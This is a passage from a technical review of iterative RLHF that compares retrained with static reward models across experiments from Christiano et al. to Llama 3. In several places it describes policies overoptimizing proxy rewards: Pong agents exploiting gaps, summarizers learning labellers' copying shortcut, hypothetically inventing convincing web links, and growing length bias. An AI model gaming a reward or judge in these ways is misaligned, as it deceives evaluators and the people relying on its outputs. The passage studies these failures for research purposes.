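### A design that would separate the causes

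A clean experiment would vary where the responses come from and how many comparisons the reward model trains on, independently of each other. Wolf and colleagues already have four of the six combinations:

| Source of responses | 1,000 comparisons | 4,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| SFT policy only | Round one | Not run |
| All four rounds | Equal-sized sample | Pooled data |
| Latest policy only | Latest comparisons | Not run |

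Comparing results within a column shows the effect of fresh samples at a fixed training-set size, and comparing them within a row shows the effect of more labels from the same source. The most valuable missing run is the static reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons, with four pairs of SFT responses for each of the 1,000 prompts. The pooled reward model in round four also trains on 4,000 comparisons, which are all the labels the simulated project has bought, so the two models would have the same label budget and the same amount of training data. If the static model matched the pooled one, buying all the labels at the start would work just as well.

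This run would need little compute. On one A100 processor, it should take a quarter as long as four rounds, or about 13 hours per seed including scoring. Eight seeds would take a little over 100 hours.

To keep everything else equal, each policy should start from the SFT policy with a new optimizer and value function, be penalized for KL divergence from the SFT policy, and train for 6,000 steps. The experimenter should rescale the reward models so that their scores have the same spread on a common set of responses. Otherwise the same β would constrain some policies less than others. The policies will still end at different KL distances, so the experimenter should compare gold scores at distances that every run reaches. Each run's peak and final gold scores would show whether the advantage survives early stopping.

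Four runs could separate the effect of moving the KL reference from the effects of retraining the reward model. The first would move the reference after every stage but keep the static reward model. The second would also train a new reward model at each stage on the original comparisons, weighted equally. The third would add importance weights, and the fourth would replace the original comparisons with an equal number of newly labelled comparisons of fresh samples. All four would use the same resets and number of steps, so each run would make only one change to the previous one.

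Small differences would take many seeds to detect. If win rates vary between seeds as much as they did for Ackermann and colleagues, it would take about four seeds per run for a 4-point difference to be two standard errors from zero. For the 1.1-point difference between two stages and the moved reference, it would take about fifty, or fewer if the runs share their SFT policies and preference data.

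## Early controlled comparisons of retrained and static reward models

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic tested reward model retraining using models far weaker than current ones. The effect sizes are now mostly of historical interest, but the designs still matter because three of the four projects compared fresh samples with samples from the starting policy at equal or nearly equal label counts. Two of those comparisons used human labellers and judges, unlike the simulation by Wolf and colleagues.

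### Collecting every label at the start

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the game score or the task's reward. The agent produced short clips of its behavior, a judge picked the better of two clips, and a reward model learned to predict the judge's choices. Labelling continued while the agent trained. In a robotics run with 700 labels, the first 175 were for clips from a randomly initialized agent, and the judge gave the rest at a falling rate as the agent improved.

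To test whether this timing mattered, Christiano and colleagues also ran a version that collected all its labels at the start. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels, so there was no labeller error and the researchers could measure true reward directly. They kept the learning algorithm the same and used 700 labels per run for the robotics tasks (results averaged over five runs) and 5,500 for Atari (averaged over three). According to an appendix, one Atari variant, apparently this one, had only 5,000.

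Agents trained only on early labels performed poorly. Their reward models had captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part led to strange behavior. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long, repetitive rallies. A random Pong player loses points constantly and rarely scores, so the early clips probably gave the reward model much more information about losing points than about scoring them.

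This comparison isolates the timing of the labels well, but the case is extreme. The agents began by acting at random and weren't penalized for moving away from that behavior, whereas an SFT policy already writes passable responses. The experiment shows that a static reward model can fail badly when the policy changes completely, but it doesn't measure how much a language model would lose from using one.

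The Atari runs also differed from later projects by training the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new clips would carry enough weight. Wolf and colleagues later got their best results by pooling the data from every round, but clips of a random agent probably become outdated faster than an SFT policy's responses.

### Online and offline labels for text

Ziegler and colleagues extended the comparison to language models in 2019, using the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers chose the best of four responses each time. In the offline runs, all of these responses came from the starting policy, while in the online runs, labelling and retraining of the reward model continued during reinforcement learning.

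There were two kinds of task. The style tasks asked for a continuation of a book excerpt that was either positive or vividly descriptive. The summarization tasks used Reddit posts and news articles. For each one, three labellers per prompt then judged responses from the finished policies on 1,024 prompts, with the majority deciding:

| Task | Labels in each run | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
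| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit summaries instead of 64%, without explaining the difference.

Fresh samples made no clear difference on the two style tasks, where there was little left to improve. Policies trained on 20,000 offline labels beat those trained on 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues also kept the policies close to where they started by adjusting the KL penalty during training to aim for 10 nats on positive continuations and 6 on descriptive ones. This gave a static reward model less unfamiliar text to score.

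The policy changed much more on the summarization tasks. The starting policy opened 1.3% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, and the policy trained on 60,000 online labels did so 28.3% of the time. For news articles, the share rose from 10.4% to 77.6%. The policy had learned to copy most of its summary sentences straight from the source. Offline labels would have included far fewer comparisons between copied summaries, so fresh samples should help here.

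With 1,024 prompts, sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points, but the size of the advantage is less certain than that because each condition had a single training run. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 online labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Doubling the labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so variation between runs can probably produce a 60–40 split by itself, and 64–36 isn't much larger. The advantage was similar on both datasets, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but two pairs of runs are still very few.

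Automatic ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with a human-written summary, provide little additional support. On news, the online policy averaged 28.7 and the offline one 25.6, but Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may be largely noise. On Reddit posts, the scores were almost equal, at 11.2 and 11.1.

The summarization runs also held the penalty strength β fixed rather than the KL distance. Ziegler and colleagues had found that runs with the same β could end at quite different distances, so they controlled the distance directly in some other experiments. The online summarization policies may simply have moved further from the starting policy.

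The labellers' preferences are another complication. They preferred the online policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, which is hard to believe of a 2019 model that mostly copied. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same best summary 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time (the main text gives 46%). Guessing would give 25%.

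Part of the online policy's advantage may therefore come from learning the labellers' shortcut more thoroughly. Some of it was probably a real improvement, since the researchers read the summaries themselves and found that the offline policy's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate.

### Why developers moved to batches

Despite these results, Ziegler and colleagues decided against continuous labelling for future work. It combined data collection, reward model training and reinforcement learning in one running system, so a bug in any of them broke the whole system. They often had to switch back to offline training to find a fault.

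Label quality also suffered. Labels had to arrive quickly, so the reward model might already have trained on a careless worker's answers by the time the labelling company identified that worker. To check workers, the company used test questions with known answers, built from the starting policy's responses. As the policy changed, these questions began to look different from the real ones, so a worker could in principle have spotted them. If these problems made the online labels worse, the comparison understates the benefit of fresh samples.

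OpenAI's next summarization project collected labels in batches, which avoids most of these problems. Stiennon and colleagues had time to train labellers and give them feedback between batches. On pairs of summaries from one supervised policy, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team also included comparisons of supervised and human-written summaries in most batches to detect changes in the labellers' standards, and the results stayed roughly constant.

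Their appendix lists which policies produced the summaries in every batch. Adding up the counts shows how late the fresh samples arrived:

| Reward model | New comparisons | With a summary from an RL policy | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 0 | 10,790 |
| Second | 31,124 | 0 | 41,914 |
| Third | 5,231 | 2,599 (50%) | 47,145 |
| Fourth | 17,564 | 12,081 (69%) | 64,709 |

Almost two thirds of the labels were collected before any summaries were sampled from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, although the second batch included some best-of-8 summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample, and they also improved the training settings and cleaned the data between reward models. The project therefore can't show what retraining itself contributed.

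"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" includes an example of retraining on samples that were not fresh enough. Stiennon and colleagues optimized a series of policies against their third reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties and had people judge the results. Quality improved under light optimization and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. That reward model had already trained on 2,599 comparisons involving an RL policy, but the policy was only 1.8 nats from its starting point. Those comparisons offered little protection for the most heavily optimized policy in the test, which reached about 250 nats.

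Fresh labels were also noisier. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on pairs of summaries sampled from a single RL policy, compared with 73% for pairs from a supervised policy.

### Checking one reward model against another

Bai and colleagues, working on Anthropic's early chat assistants, wanted to detect overoptimization without paying for new human judgments at every checkpoint. They split their dataset of about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with both.

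The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model being optimized gave the higher score. Bai and colleagues repeated the test with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust.

The test resembles checking a model on held-out data, and it has a blind spot that matters for retraining. Suppose the scores of the two reward models are

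r₁ = q + s + e₁ and r₂ = q + s + e₂

where q is true quality, s is the error that both models share, and e₁ and e₂ are their separate errors. Optimizing against r₁ favors responses with a high s and a high e₁. The true gap for the first model is s + e₁, but the difference between the scores is e₁ − e₂, so the shared error cancels out.

Reward models trained on different halves of the data are likely to share errors caused by unrepresentative samples. In the earlier example of answer length, both models would learn the same mistake, and only fresh samples would expose it. Errors that differ between the models come partly from the limited number of comparisons, and more labels from the same source would reduce them.

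The divergence is good evidence of overoptimization but weak evidence that fresh samples are the right remedy. The test can still detect some effects of covariate shift, because two reward models may extrapolate differently to unfamiliar responses. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in the same ways.

### Five weeks of retraining

Bai and colleagues ran their weekly cycle of retraining for about five weeks, to fill the shortage of data at high scores. By the end they had three sets of helpfulness comparisons:

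- The base set had 44,000 comparisons of responses from the starting policy, a 52-billion-parameter model that behaved much like a language model prompted with examples of helpful dialogue.
- The rejection-sampling set had 52,000 comparisons of responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16. The reward model that chose them had trained on the base set.
- The online set had 22,000 comparisons from the succession of RLHF policies.

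The final reward model scored responses in the rejection-sampling set higher than those in the base set, and responses in the online set higher still. Its accuracy at predicting crowdworkers' choices fell across the same three sets, from 74% to 70% to 67%.

A shortage of high-scoring examples could explain the falling accuracy, but Bai and colleagues list two other causes for a similar pattern elsewhere in their data. Good responses may be harder to tell apart, and two high-scoring responses in a pair usually have close scores. Fresh labels address the shortage but not the other two causes.

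Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the online program to those trained on static data (the base and rejection-sampling sets). The paper shows the difference in Elo points only in graphs. The comparison was uneven because the online policies' reward model had about 20% more data and could process conversations twice as long, and the researchers had improved the reinforcement learning settings in the meantime.

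### The same number of labels from different policies

Bai and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets, so the totals were nearly equal. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using identical settings and training only for helpfulness. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

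The design closely resembles the equal-sized sample in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, but it uses human labels, about 44 times as many comparisons and a policy more than 100 times as large. The result makes it unlikely that newer samples help only when gold models provide the labels or the networks are very small. Among these early studies, it is the best evidence that the source of the comparisons matters, not just their number.

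The experiment is weaker evidence for repeated retraining, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs only a single trained reward model and no reinforcement learning. If most of the improvement came from that data, one extra batch of best-of-16 responses might have worked nearly as well as five weeks of updates. A run with equal parts base and rejection-sampled data would have tested this.

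As in the simulation, the training sets were the same size but the label budgets were different. By the end of the program, Bai and colleagues had collected 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, so a developer with the same budget could have trained a static reward model on 118,000 base comparisons instead of 44,000. Nobody tested whether that would have eliminated the difference.

The pool of crowdworkers changed along with the samples, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved. Later labels may have been better for that reason alone. But experienced workers may also have drifted toward more unusual conversations, which would make the newer data less representative.

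The prompts also differed. Crowdworkers wrote their own messages to whichever model was available, so they might ask a better model different questions. Each policy then trained on prompts from its own reward model's data, plus some generated by a language model. The policy trained with the mixture may have benefited from more varied prompts.

The experiment compared one pair of runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. It also combined all the online updates into a single set, so it can't show whether the fifth week of updates helped less than the first.

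### What human win rates can and cannot measure

A human win rate measures how often people prefer one policy's responses to another's. It doesn't depend on a gold model, so it can reveal flaws that neither the gold nor the proxy reward model penalizes. If the judges are careful and represent the people the policy is meant to serve, a higher win rate is direct evidence of better responses.

Comparing a run that retrains the reward model with one that keeps it static doesn't measure the gap between proxy and true reward in either run. The policy from the retrained run could win even if its reward model overrates it as much as the static model overrates the other policy. Measuring the gap requires comparing each reward model's predictions with people's choices.

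Bai and colleagues convert reward model scores to Elo, with one point of score corresponding to about 174 Elo points. If a hypothetical policy gains 2 points over the starting policy, the reward model predicts a gain of 348 Elo points, or a win rate of 88%. If people prefer the trained policy only 76% of the time, its real gain is about 200 Elo points, or 1.15 points of score, so the reward model has overestimated the improvement by roughly 0.85 points. The conversion is approximate because it uses average scores, and it becomes unreliable when nearly everyone prefers the same policy.

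Bai and colleagues compared human ratings with predictions while training two online policies. The policies improved substantially, but the ratings did not match the predictions, so a gap evidently remained after weeks of retraining. To show how much retraining had narrowed the gap, they would have needed the same measurement for a policy trained against the base reward model.

Using the same kind of labellers for training and evaluation adds a bias that more data doesn't remove. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A policy that learned to invent convincing links could win more comparisons after every round of retraining.

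## Llama 2 and Llama 3: what production rounds show

Bai and colleagues used about 44,000 comparisons per reward model in their equal-data experiment. The following year, Meta used more than 30 times as many to train Llama 2-Chat, a family of openly released chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes most of the process. The reward models became more accurate as labels accumulated, later chat models scored better than earlier ones, and the team saw no sign of overoptimization. But Meta was building a product, and too much changed between versions to tell how much of the improvement came from retraining on fresh samples.

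### Fourteen batches and five versions

Meta fine-tuned the first chat model on 27,540 human-written demonstrations, then switched to collecting comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different variants of the chat model. They also rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about safety, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each.

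The labels arrived in 14 weekly batches:

| Batch | New comparisons | Running total | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 259 |

Batches grew because Meta brought in more annotators, who also got faster with practice. More than half of the comparisons came from the last four batches.

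As the batches came in, Touvron and colleagues trained new reward models and used them to produce five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. They don't say which batches went into which version, so readers can't calculate the gain per label. They trained the final helpfulness reward model on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, mixed with safety comparisons and public preference datasets. They had also used the public data to start training the first reward models, so those models weren't limited to the few thousand labels in the first batch.

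Up to RLHF-V4, Meta optimized its chat models only with rejection sampling fine-tuning. The latest 70-billion-parameter chat model generated K responses to each prompt, the best reward model available at the time scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the next version on the highest-scoring responses. Meta also fine-tuned the smaller chat models on the large model's selected responses instead of their own. After V4, Meta added PPO, starting from the rejection sampling checkpoint.

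Meta restarted each version from the base model. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by restarting, but Meta's restart was less complete because each new model was trained on responses generated by its predecessor, and so retained much of the predecessor's optimization.

Neither method pushed the policy very hard within one version. Touvron and colleagues don't state K, but they plot rewards for up to 100 samples. Keeping the best of 100 adds about 3.6 nats of KL distance by the best-of-n formula. The PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses, and the team used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. In Bai and colleagues' test with two reward models, the scores began to diverge at around 150,000 samples. A static reward model might therefore have been adequate for any single version, but using it for all five would have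 been riskier.

### Why accuracy can stall while the reward model improves

Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset. Accuracy generally rose with model size and the amount of data, and had not levelled off by the last batch.

The final accuracies still look low. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, and the safety reward model agreed on 64.5% of safety comparisons. The same helpfulness model reached 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries. Much of the difference probably comes from how close the two responses were, because accuracy depended heavily on the annotator's rating:

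| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

As the chat models improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good responses. The share of pairs in the bottom category rose sharply over the batches, and the share in the top category fell.

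This can lower average accuracy even if the reward model stays the same. In a hypothetical example, an early batch is split evenly among the four ratings, while a later batch has 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of its pairs in those categories, from the clearest preference to the weakest. The same helpfulness reward model would score 66.0% on the early batch and 61.7% on the later one. A better reward model might only offset that loss, so its average accuracy would appear to stall. Annotators also agree less on close pairs, which limits how accurate any reward model can be. Accuracy on clearly different pairs is therefore more informative, and Touvron and colleagues say it matters most for improving the chat model.

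The Llama 2 paper says that a reward model's accuracy can "quickly degrade" when it hasn't seen the latest chat model's responses. The paper cites earlier work for this and doesn't report a measurement, although Meta had the data for one. The team held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch, so it could have measured how quickly a reward model loses accuracy without retraining by testing an early one on each later batch, separately for each preference rating.

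The rising accuracy curve doesn't isolate the effect of fresh samples, because the last reward models were trained on about 255 times as many of Meta's comparisons as the first batch contained, and more labels help even without fresh samples. If the rule that Aouad and colleagues fitted to static reward models extends to 1.4 million comparisons, the growth in data alone would add about 80% as much gold score as going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons did in their experiments. The public data used at the start would reduce this figure.

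Touvron and colleagues expect that, other things being equal, making the reward model more accurate will directly improve the chat model. Later experiments by Raychev and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because policies trained with more accurate judges were often worse.

### Win rates from three kinds of judge

Touvron and colleagues compared successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. When Meta's own reward models were the judge, Llama 2-Chat won more than half the comparisons on both sets from RLHF-V3 onward. Its lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

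The reward-model results are weak evidence of better responses. At each iteration, the team chose among candidate models partly by their scores from the latest reward models, so the chosen models had an advantage when similar reward models scored them again. The team did not use GPT-4 to choose among them, so its judgments are more useful evidence.

Human raters were less favourable than GPT-4. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters each, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, it won about 53%. The human and GPT-4 evaluations used different prompts, so the difference between their results doesn't measure GPT-4's bias. In the human evaluation, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose from 36% to 44% when Meta removed ChatGPT's system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation).

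These human results are for the finished models and don't show what each round contributed, but Meta's labelling process must have produced some of that information. To check for regressions, the team had both the new version and the previous one supply responses for the next batch of comparisons. The share that the new version won would be a human win rate for that round, and comparing it with the win rate the reward model predicted would show how much the reward model had overestimated the improvement. Touvron and colleagues don't report either win rate for these comparisons.

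### The check for overoptimization

Touvron and colleagues also checked for overoptimization by scoring their chat models with a more general reward model, trained on a variety of public preference datasets. The warning sign would have been a divergence between its scores and those of their own reward models, as in Bai and colleagues' test with two reward models.

Touvron and colleagues had "not yet observed any such divergence" and hypothesize that iterative updates may be helping to prevent it. Elsewhere they are more definite, saying that collecting new comparisons as the model improves is crucial for keeping the reward models within distribution. The lack of divergence fits that view, but a static reward model might have passed the same check. The paper also gives no scores from the general reward model, so readers can't see how closely it agreed with Llama 2's own reward models.

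The general reward model may not have been a sensitive check. Touvron and colleagues don't report its accuracy, but two other public reward models, SteamSHP-XL and Open Assistant, agreed with Meta's annotators on only 52.8% and 53.8% of helpfulness comparisons. Averaging over many prompts would help a weak model detect a broad decline in quality, but would help less with a subtle flaw that the model doesn't recognize.

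Shared errors are another problem, as they were for Bai and colleagues. Meta trained its reward models partly on public preference data, so they may even have shared training examples with the reward model used to check them. If both overvalued long answers, for instance, a policy that wrote increasingly long ones would have raised both scores.

Average response length in the comparison data rose by more than 60% between the first and last batches. Touvron and colleagues say they deliberately collected more multi-turn conversations, but the average number of turns barely changed (4.4 in the first batch and 4.3 in the last). Harder prompts or a learned preference for length could explain the longer responses. In the human evaluation, the win rate against ChatGPT showed no trend with the combined length of prompt and responses, which is somewhat reassuring, but that analysis doesn't show whether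 raters favoured the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

Another check compared reward scores with human ratings on a seven-point scale. Higher-rated responses got higher reward scores on average, and Touvron and colleagues consider the reward models well calibrated overall. This supports using the scores to evaluate single responses. To test for overoptimization, they would need to repeat the comparison for each version and see whether responses with the same reward score got lower human ratings in later versions.

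### The model that forgot how to rhyme

Up to RLHF-V3, Meta fine-tuned each new version only on the best responses from the version before it. The models kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines in poems. The researchers noticed this by reading the model's responses.

From then on, the Llama 2 team also included top-scoring responses from all earlier versions. They say this improved performance considerably and fixed the problem, but they give no figures.

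The regression shows that a skill can disappear even when each version trains only on its predecessor's highest-scoring responses. Suppose 2% of V2's poems rhymed and the reward model always scored rhyming poems highest. With 10 samples per prompt, at least one would rhyme for about 18% of prompts, so V3 would have trained on a larger share of rhyming poems than V2 produced. The actual decline suggests that the reward model gave rhyme too little weight, that V2 almost never rhymed, or that the fine-tuning data contained too few poems. Retraining the reward model might have corrected the first problem, but it couldn't by itself have supplied responses that the policy no longer wrote.

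Meta's fix was to pool the policy's training data across rounds, much as Wolf and colleagues pooled the reward model's training data. This makes V3 harder to compare with later versions, because the policy's training data and its reward model changed at about the same time.

### What else changed between versions

Fresh samples and extra labels were only two of many changes:

- Annotators started with fairly simple prompts and moved on to harder ones. When Meta scored responses to prompts from successive batches, the scores fell, which Touvron and colleagues take as a sign that the prompts had become more difficult.
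- The annotators gained experience, and new ones joined.
- After V3, Meta introduced Ghost Attention, a fine-tuning method that helps the model keep following an instruction given at the start of a conversation.
- The team readjusted the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, because RLHF changed which setting worked best.
- Red-teaming exercises, in which people tried to provoke unsafe responses, supplied additional training data for both the chat and reward models.
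- After V4, PPO joined rejection sampling.

During PPO, Touvron and colleagues standardized the reward scores before applying the KL penalty, which limited one possible confound, a change in the spread of the scores.

The Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers describe no chat model trained against a static reward model. A simple control would have trained a second V5 of Llama 2's chat model with the reward model used for V1, keeping everything else the same. That would have measured the combined value of all the later labels. To isolate the effect of fresh samples, Meta would also have needed a reward model trained on an equally large set of comparisons between the first chat model's responses. A company would probably not pay for more than a million extra labels, but the project could easily have afforded a version with 50,000 labels on each side.

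### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta repeated the approach in six rounds a year later, for models of up to 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how, in every round, Meta collected new preference labels and fine-tuning data and generated new synthetic data from the latest models.

Each round began with a reward model trained on all the preference data available so far. The best recent chat model then wrote 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected one. Meta fine-tuned the pre-trained model on these selections and other data, then applied DPO. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute at this scale and performed better.

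The reward model had a smaller role in Llama 3 than in Llama 2's final version. Meta used it to choose fine-tuning examples and help filter out poor data, while DPO trained the policy directly on human comparisons. Choosing the best of 10 to 30 responses adds only about 1.4 to 2.4 nats of KL distance, which leaves little room to exploit the reward model within a round. Retraining it therefore probably mattered less for preventing overoptimization than it would have with long PPO runs.

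The reward model learned from every batch, while DPO relied mainly on the most recent ones so that its examples would be closer to the current policy's output. Training the reward model on all batches matches the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, in which pooled data worked best. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't compare either choice with the alternative.

Meta also changed how it handled close comparisons, training only on pairs in which annotators had rated one response as better or significantly better. If close pairs became more common from round to round, as they had for Llama 2, a growing share of each batch would have gone unused, which would be another reason for later rounds to add less per label.

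Some annotators also improved the preferred response, either by editing it or by asking the model to revise it. The reward model learned to rank the edited version first, the original choice second and the rejected response last. This could help with the shortage of high-scoring examples that Bai and colleagues identified, because an edited response can be better than anything the current policy would write on its own. Without edits, getting such examples would mean waiting another round for a better policy.

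Meta's coding experiments show that new samples need reliable checking. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own generated solutions didn't help and sometimes made it worse. The team then ran the generated code through automatic checks and tests, let the model correct its mistakes, and kept only solutions that passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Meta used these examples for fine-tuning, not for training the reward model, but the same principle applies to retraining, because a reward model can't learn about quality from a fresh response without an informative label.

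"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports no scores for individual post-training rounds, so readers can't tell whether the sixth round helped less than the second. Even with those scores, they couldn't isolate the effect of retraining the reward model, because Meta changed other things over the rounds. It made prompts harder, adjusted the data mix in each round, added filters for habits such as excessive apologizing, and introduced system prompts to improve the style of sampled responses. It also averaged the weights of models from several experiments at each stage.

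### Accounts of later practice

Repeated rounds have since become normal, though descriptions of them often omit measurements. The Interconnects newsletter post *frontier model post training* lists multiple rounds of training and generation as part of a standard recipe, citing the reports on Llama 3.1, Nvidia's Nemotron 340B and Apple's foundation models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, notes that production systems rarely use a single pass of RLHF and that developers keep updating both the preference data and the reward models. Neither passage estimates how much an additional round contributes.

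*CharacterFlywheel*, a 2026 paper on a production chat system, is more informative because it reports reward model accuracy before and after several updates. This is close to the test that Meta could have run on its 14 held-out sets, and the batch-by-batch results support the claim that reward models need examples from recent policies.

Outside production, *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* reports results round by round. Each round contains two policy updates and one reward model update. Both models improved further in the second round, but two rounds are too few to find a plateau like the one Wolf and colleagues observed after three rounds.

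## Open pipelines and reward models updated during training

Few open projects can pay people for new comparisons every week, as Meta did, so most have a model label the policy's responses instead. They still call the procedure iterative or online RLHF, a name that covers two practices. Some pipelines train the policy on fresh pairs each round but label them all with one fixed reward model, while others retrain the reward model.

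### Fresh pairs from a fixed reward model

Refreshing the pairs can raise the gold score without any change to the reward model, so such gains aren't evidence about retraining it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reward model overrates answers that flatter the user. A policy trained once with DPO, on pairs of SFT responses, reaches a gold score of 0.6. In later rounds, the policy writes new pairs, the same reward model labels them, and DPO trains on those too. The policy now learns from its own mistakes, such as drifting off topic, and its gold score rises to 0.9. But in round four the reward model overrates flattery as much as it did in round one. If correcting that error would raise the gold score to 1.2, the extra rounds have recovered none of that further 0.3.

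The gain from 0.6 to 0.9 came from optimizing the policy better against an unchanged reward model. PPO scores the current policy's responses at every step, so the static PPO runs in earlier experiments already had this benefit. Iterative DPO may beat offline DPO only because it gains the same benefit.

DPO complicates the distinction because it fits a reward model implicitly. Rearranging the formula for the theoretical best policy under the KL penalty gives

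r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two responses. DPO puts the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy to fit the labels. With β = 0.1, if training has made one response 20 times as likely and another half as likely, their implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × log 40, or about 0.37. Used as a reward model, the policy then predicts that a labeller would choose the first response 59% of the time.

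Each round of DPO on new pairs therefore retrains an implicit reward model. This implicit model can learn something new about people's preferences if people label the pairs, but if a fixed reward model labels them, it learns to imitate the fixed model's judgments of the policy's latest responses, including the mistaken ones.

### Three rounds with one reward model

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a complete open recipe that refreshes the preference pairs but keeps the reward model fixed. They trained the reward model once, on public preference datasets, and then ran three rounds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. In each round, the policy answered 20,000 prompts several times, the reward model selected the best and worst answers to each prompt, and DPO trained on all the pairs collected so far. The SFT policy remained the KL reference throughout,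 so a moving reference can't explain the gains. Each round continued from the previous round's policy, which halved the training time compared with restarting, and they noticed no drop in performance.

They also repeated the three rounds with a length penalty subtracted from the reward, and with a different reward model, UltraRM-13B. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates below adjust for length:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
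|---|---|---|
| SFT policy | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| Three rounds | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1% |
| Three rounds with UltraRM-13B | 20.7% | 24.3% |

With the project's own reward model, three rounds clearly beat offline DPO. With UltraRM-13B, they did slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly better on Arena-Hard, so the benefit of fresh pairs depended on the reward model. UltraRM-13B also favoured long answers more strongly. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with length, compared with 0.06 for the project's own model, and the policy trained with it wrote longer answers.

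Dong and colleagues note that iteration amplifies this length bias. They corrected it by hand with a penalty that made answers about 42% shorter. They suggest that the lower Arena-Hard score may partly reflect the benchmark's bias toward long answers. Retraining the reward model on human labels could in principle correct such a bias without a developer noticing it first, but they didn't test that. The main results also cover only the final policy, so they don't show how quickly the gains shrank from round to round.

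### What fresh labels add to fresh pairs

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared fixed and fresh sources of labels more directly in an earlier simulation. The policy had 3 billion parameters, UltraRM-13B was the gold model, and each method could use about 77,000 gold labels. Offline DPO used them all on pairs from the starting data and reached a gold score of 2.15.

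Two other methods trained a proxy reward model on the same offline labels, then used it to label new responses without updating it. The simpler one, rejection sampling optimization (RSO), generates responses from the SFT policy, keeps a subset that resembles what the best policy for the proxy would produce, and trains on that subset with DPO. RSO reached 2.25.

The problem with RSO is that the SFT policy may hardly ever write such responses. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, with β = 0.1 and a gap of one reward point between average and best responses, the acceptance rate is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Their multi-step version approaches the same target through a series of intermediate policies. Using eleven steps would raise each step's acceptance rate to about 40%. The multi-step version reached a gold score of 2.59 with the proxy still fixed.

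The last method started with 25,000 offline labels and used the other 52,000 on fresh responses over three rounds of DPO, with the gold model labelling every pair. It reached 2.67, a gain of 0.52 points over offline DPO. Refreshing the responses with a fixed proxy had already produced 0.44 points of that gain (85%) without any new information about preferences, and fresh gold labels added the remaining 0.08.

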